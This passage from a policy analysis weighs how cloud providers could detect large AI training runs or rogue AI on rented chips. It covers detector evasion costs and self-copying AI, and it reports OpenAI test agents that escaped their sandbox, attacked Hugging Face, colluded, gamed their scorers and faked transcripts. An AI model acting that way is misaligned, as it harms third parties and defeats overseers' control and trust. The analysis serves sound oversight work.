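| Frequent hardware counters | Is the job training? | Measured: 98.9% of training found, about 43% under the hardest disguise (Rahman and Tajdari) | Which known model is running; perhaps a new model's approximate size | Mainly AI developers |
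| Program-level traces | How large is the running model? | Measured for model size; little evidence of a gain in detecting training | Details of a model's design | AI developers |
| Memory and content | What is the work for? | High for known malicious software; plausible for a model's purpose | Code, weights, data, prompts | Developers, their users, and people whom the data describes |

Billing records give the most useful information for the least intrusion on customers, because the provider already has them and can use them to narrow thousands of customers to the few who rented enough chips for a very large run.

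A bill shows how many chips a customer rented but not whether the customer used them, so a customer might explain missing hours by saying that the chips were idle. Coarse data, such as hourly power readings, could provide a modest check on that claim. These readings measure the amount of computation poorly because, as Heim and colleagues note, power does not rise in proportion to performance. Heim and colleagues also cite classifiers that identified supercomputer workloads from power draw alone about as accurately as other methods, but an hourly average would probably lose much of the detail that such classifiers need.

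A cheap power meter on the whole server can also catch some evasion that more detailed readings from the GPU miss. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on a desktop computer, the parts other than the GPU drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Under four of their disguises, those parts drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy. The GPU's own counters did not show this extra work.

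Frequent counter readings are most useful when a customer has enough chips for a large training run but says it is doing only inference, because neither the bill nor the average power draw can show whether that is true. They add much less when a customer openly trains models, since the provider would only confirm what it already knew. So far, researchers such as Chaudhuri and colleagues have identified only known models from such readings. A reasonable rule would be to read counters only when a customer's bill and declaration leave a doubt that the counters could resolve.

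Adding program-level traces to routine monitoring is hard to justify. The main extra information they provide is the model's size, which matters only under a rule that limits model size. But they also reveal more of the design and, with current tools, severely slow the customer's work.

Only a workload's content can show what a model is for, but the developer already has that content and can check for misuse without disclosing it to anyone new. A provider has a better case for reading content when it runs a hosted model itself or when a court has issued a warrant.

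### A run of 10²⁶ operations

A worked example shows how much the choice of customers matters. It rests on these assumptions:

- The rule covers training runs of at least 10²⁶ operations.
- Each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, after allowing for inefficient software.
- The provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 50 rent enough chips for such a run.
- The provider's classifier gives one verdict on each customer and wrongly flags 3.06% of those that are not training.

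The run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 90 days with about 32,000 chips. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 chips for the same period because they assume each chip delivers about half as much. A provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss an efficient developer, as well as one that spread the run over a year with about 8,000 chips. The threshold should therefore depend on total operations, and the provider should assume the customer's software is efficient.

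Executive Order 14110, now revoked, also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. If the chips in the example run at 40% of their peak speed, the combined peak of all 32,000 is 3.2 × 10¹⁹, about a third of the threshold, so a company could have done a reportable training run on a cluster it did not have to report.

Billing records narrow the 10,000 customers to 50. If none of the 50 is training, the classifier wrongly flags about two of them, compared with about 306 if the provider classifies everyone. Almost all of those 306 are among the 9,950 customers who did not have enough chips for the run, so classifying those customers adds almost nothing to the search, except perhaps when a run is split among many accounts.

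Suppose one of the 50 is secretly training and the classifier catches it. Investigators who looked only at the 50 would have about three customers to question, one of them guilty. Investigators who looked at everyone would have about 307. If each inquiry took two working days, the first investigation would take about a week and the second more than 600 working days.

Many of the 50 would probably be open about training models. If 40 of them declared training, the provider would need to classify only the other ten and would expect 0.3 false flags. A truthful declaration saves both the provider and the customer an inquiry.

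### Why the false-positive rate may change

The 3.06% false-positive rate applies to 30-second windows on one machine, not to customers. At that rate, a chip that never trained would produce about 7,900 false flags in 90 days, so a provider that treated any flag as suspicious would suspect everyone. If the provider required flags in most windows, it would suspect only customers whose software looked like training most of the time.

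The workloads and chips would differ too. A large chatbot company mostly runs inference for many users at once, which Rahman and Tajdari did not test. They also name Google's and Amazon's AI chips among those that still need testing. The rate in practice could be lower or higher, so a provider should measure it on its own hardware, with consenting customers, before it reports anyone.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common training is. In the experiments, 62% of the runs were training and 97.4% of the classifier's flags were right. If only one customer in thousands were training secretly, the same classifier would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged. A provider that quoted the 97.4% figure to a regulator would mislead the regulator, even though the measurement was sound.

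Hiding a training run also makes it more expensive for the developer. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises, the GPU trained for four seconds in every ten and did other work for the rest. A developer that used this disguise for the run in the example would need about 80,000 chips instead of 32,000, and would stand out more in the provider's billing records. This protection is weakest against a company with a popular chatbot, because it can fill the other six seconds with inference it has to run anyway.

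### Small machines and stolen accounts

A usage threshold is less suited to detecting an AI system that has copied itself to rented hardware. If each copy needs eight chips, it uses 720 chip-days in 90 days, about one four-thousandth of the training run above. A threshold low enough to include it would also include nearly every customer that rents a single AI server. If 100 copies ran on 100 stolen accounts, no single account's usage would look large.

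Such a system would mostly be doing inference, so a training detector would miss it. A detector like Kimpson's, which flags any departure from a customer's usual work, might notice it. But at the false-alarm rate Kimpson measured, monitoring 10,000 customers with eight GPUs each would produce about 9,000 false alarms an hour. More intrusive readings would help only a little. A program-level trace might show the size of the intruder's model, but the owner's model could be the same size. Memory scanning might find a known model, but the provider would have to scan the memory of thousands of innocent customers.

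The account's owner often knows whether anyone authorized a job, so the provider could alert the owner to an unfamiliar login, a new access key or a sudden rise in spending. Customers have reason to welcome such alerts, which don't require anyone to tell a government about the customers' work.

Alerting the account's owner doesn't work if the AI system, or someone helping it, opened the account, because no honest owner would receive the alert. Checking identities might help, but ITIF points out that criminals use stolen payment details and shell companies, and buy accounts that have already passed the checks. Providers already look for payment fraud and may find some of these accounts that way. They would miss the rest, and reading every customer's hardware counters would do little to help find them.

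### Would monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented recent case of AI systems using computers without permission, so it is useful for judging what monitoring by a compute provider would have added.

The agents were OpenAI's own and were working on a cybersecurity test in its research environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they were supposed to have no internet access. They got out through flaws in Artifactory, which supplied their software packages. On July 11 they began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and by July 13 they had taken administrator-level control of part of its systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about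 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the software that scored them.

At least part of OpenAI's research environment ran in a public cloud. The cloud provider's bills would have shown a very large AI developer using a lot of computing power, as usual. Hardware counters would presumably have shown inference, which OpenAI had authorized. Chip activity looks much the same whether an agent is solving a test or attacking another company, because in both cases the agent generates text and runs commands. The kind of customer monitoring that governance proposals describe would therefore have added almost nothing.

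Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI had its own warnings. On June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after another alert, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They shut that installation down, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day. More alerts would have helped little without a rule requiring someone to stop the tests.

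OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring reads the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. That counts as content, the most intrusive level in the table, but no outside customer lost any privacy because OpenAI was reading the output of its own models on its own test. OpenAI has also told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

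The estimate of more than a day comes only from OpenAI, which made it after it knew what to look for. METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, relying heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

METR also found that agents had faked small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, for example by running a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Either way, a developer would be wise to compare transcripts with network logs that the agents cannot edit.

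A compute provider might have helped at one point in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 9, about 44 hours before the first secrets leaked, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application accepted requests from anyone, and the agents used it to relay traffic and later to run code inside Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised. If it had noticed the odd outgoing connections and warned its customer, it might have slowed the attack, although the agents had other routes. The useful evidence would have been the network connections, which a classifier that looks for AI training would have missed.

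One incident is not enough to determine how valuable monitoring is. According to OpenAI, the models themselves stayed in its own research environment throughout. If agents had copied a model to rented chips, OpenAI's internal monitoring would not have covered the copy, and the provider of those chips might have been the only company able to notice.

### Where people would draw the line

The main positions differ over whom to trust and which danger to plan for, and each depends on facts that could turn out otherwise.

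Heim and colleagues want providers to monitor the few customers, foreign and domestic, who can train frontier models. They would allow spot checks for less risky work, much as tax authorities audit selected returns, and continuous monitoring for riskier work. The worked example supports their proposal for large-scale training, because providers can sort most customers by the size of their bills and there are few false alarms. Their case would weaken if small runs became dangerous. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 of the example's chips for 90 days, so a rule that covered it would apply to many more customers. They accept that governments will have to revise the threshold as better algorithms make powerful systems cheaper to train.

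BSA, the software trade group, would rely on developers' own reports, as the EU's AI Act does, and have compute providers check only that a report exists. Supporters of this approach would be most likely to change their minds if a developer hid or misdescribed a large training run that its provider's bills would have revealed. The Hugging Face case is mixed evidence about developers' candor. OpenAI published the connection a day after finding it, but the earlier warnings stayed inside the company, and a duty to report training runs would not have covered those warnings.

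Petrie and Aarne, like Shavit, would build verification into the chips, which could cover developers that own their data centers and have no independent provider to monitor them. The approach depends mainly on whether anyone can make hardware that resists tampering by its owner. It would be undermined by a cheap way to extract the signing keys, or by a disguise that slowed training by only a few percent and still worked after the classifier had been trained on it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training would be uneconomic at frontier scale, but they leave to future work how much speed an evader who has studied the classifier would lose.

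ITIF comes closest to opposing any standing monitoring of customers. It wants the government to focus on providers with poor security and make it easier for companies and agencies to exchange information about attacks. The Hugging Face case gives this some support, because OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents by sharing what each had found, without a standing record of anyone's workloads. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

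ITIF complained in 2024 that the government had published little evidence about the threat or about how reports on customers would stop it, and wrote that American companies and groups would be more willing to support the rule if they saw such evidence. A documented case of an AI system running on rented chips, or of a developer hiding a large run, would be strong evidence if only the provider's records could have exposed it. The Hugging Face attack is not such a case.
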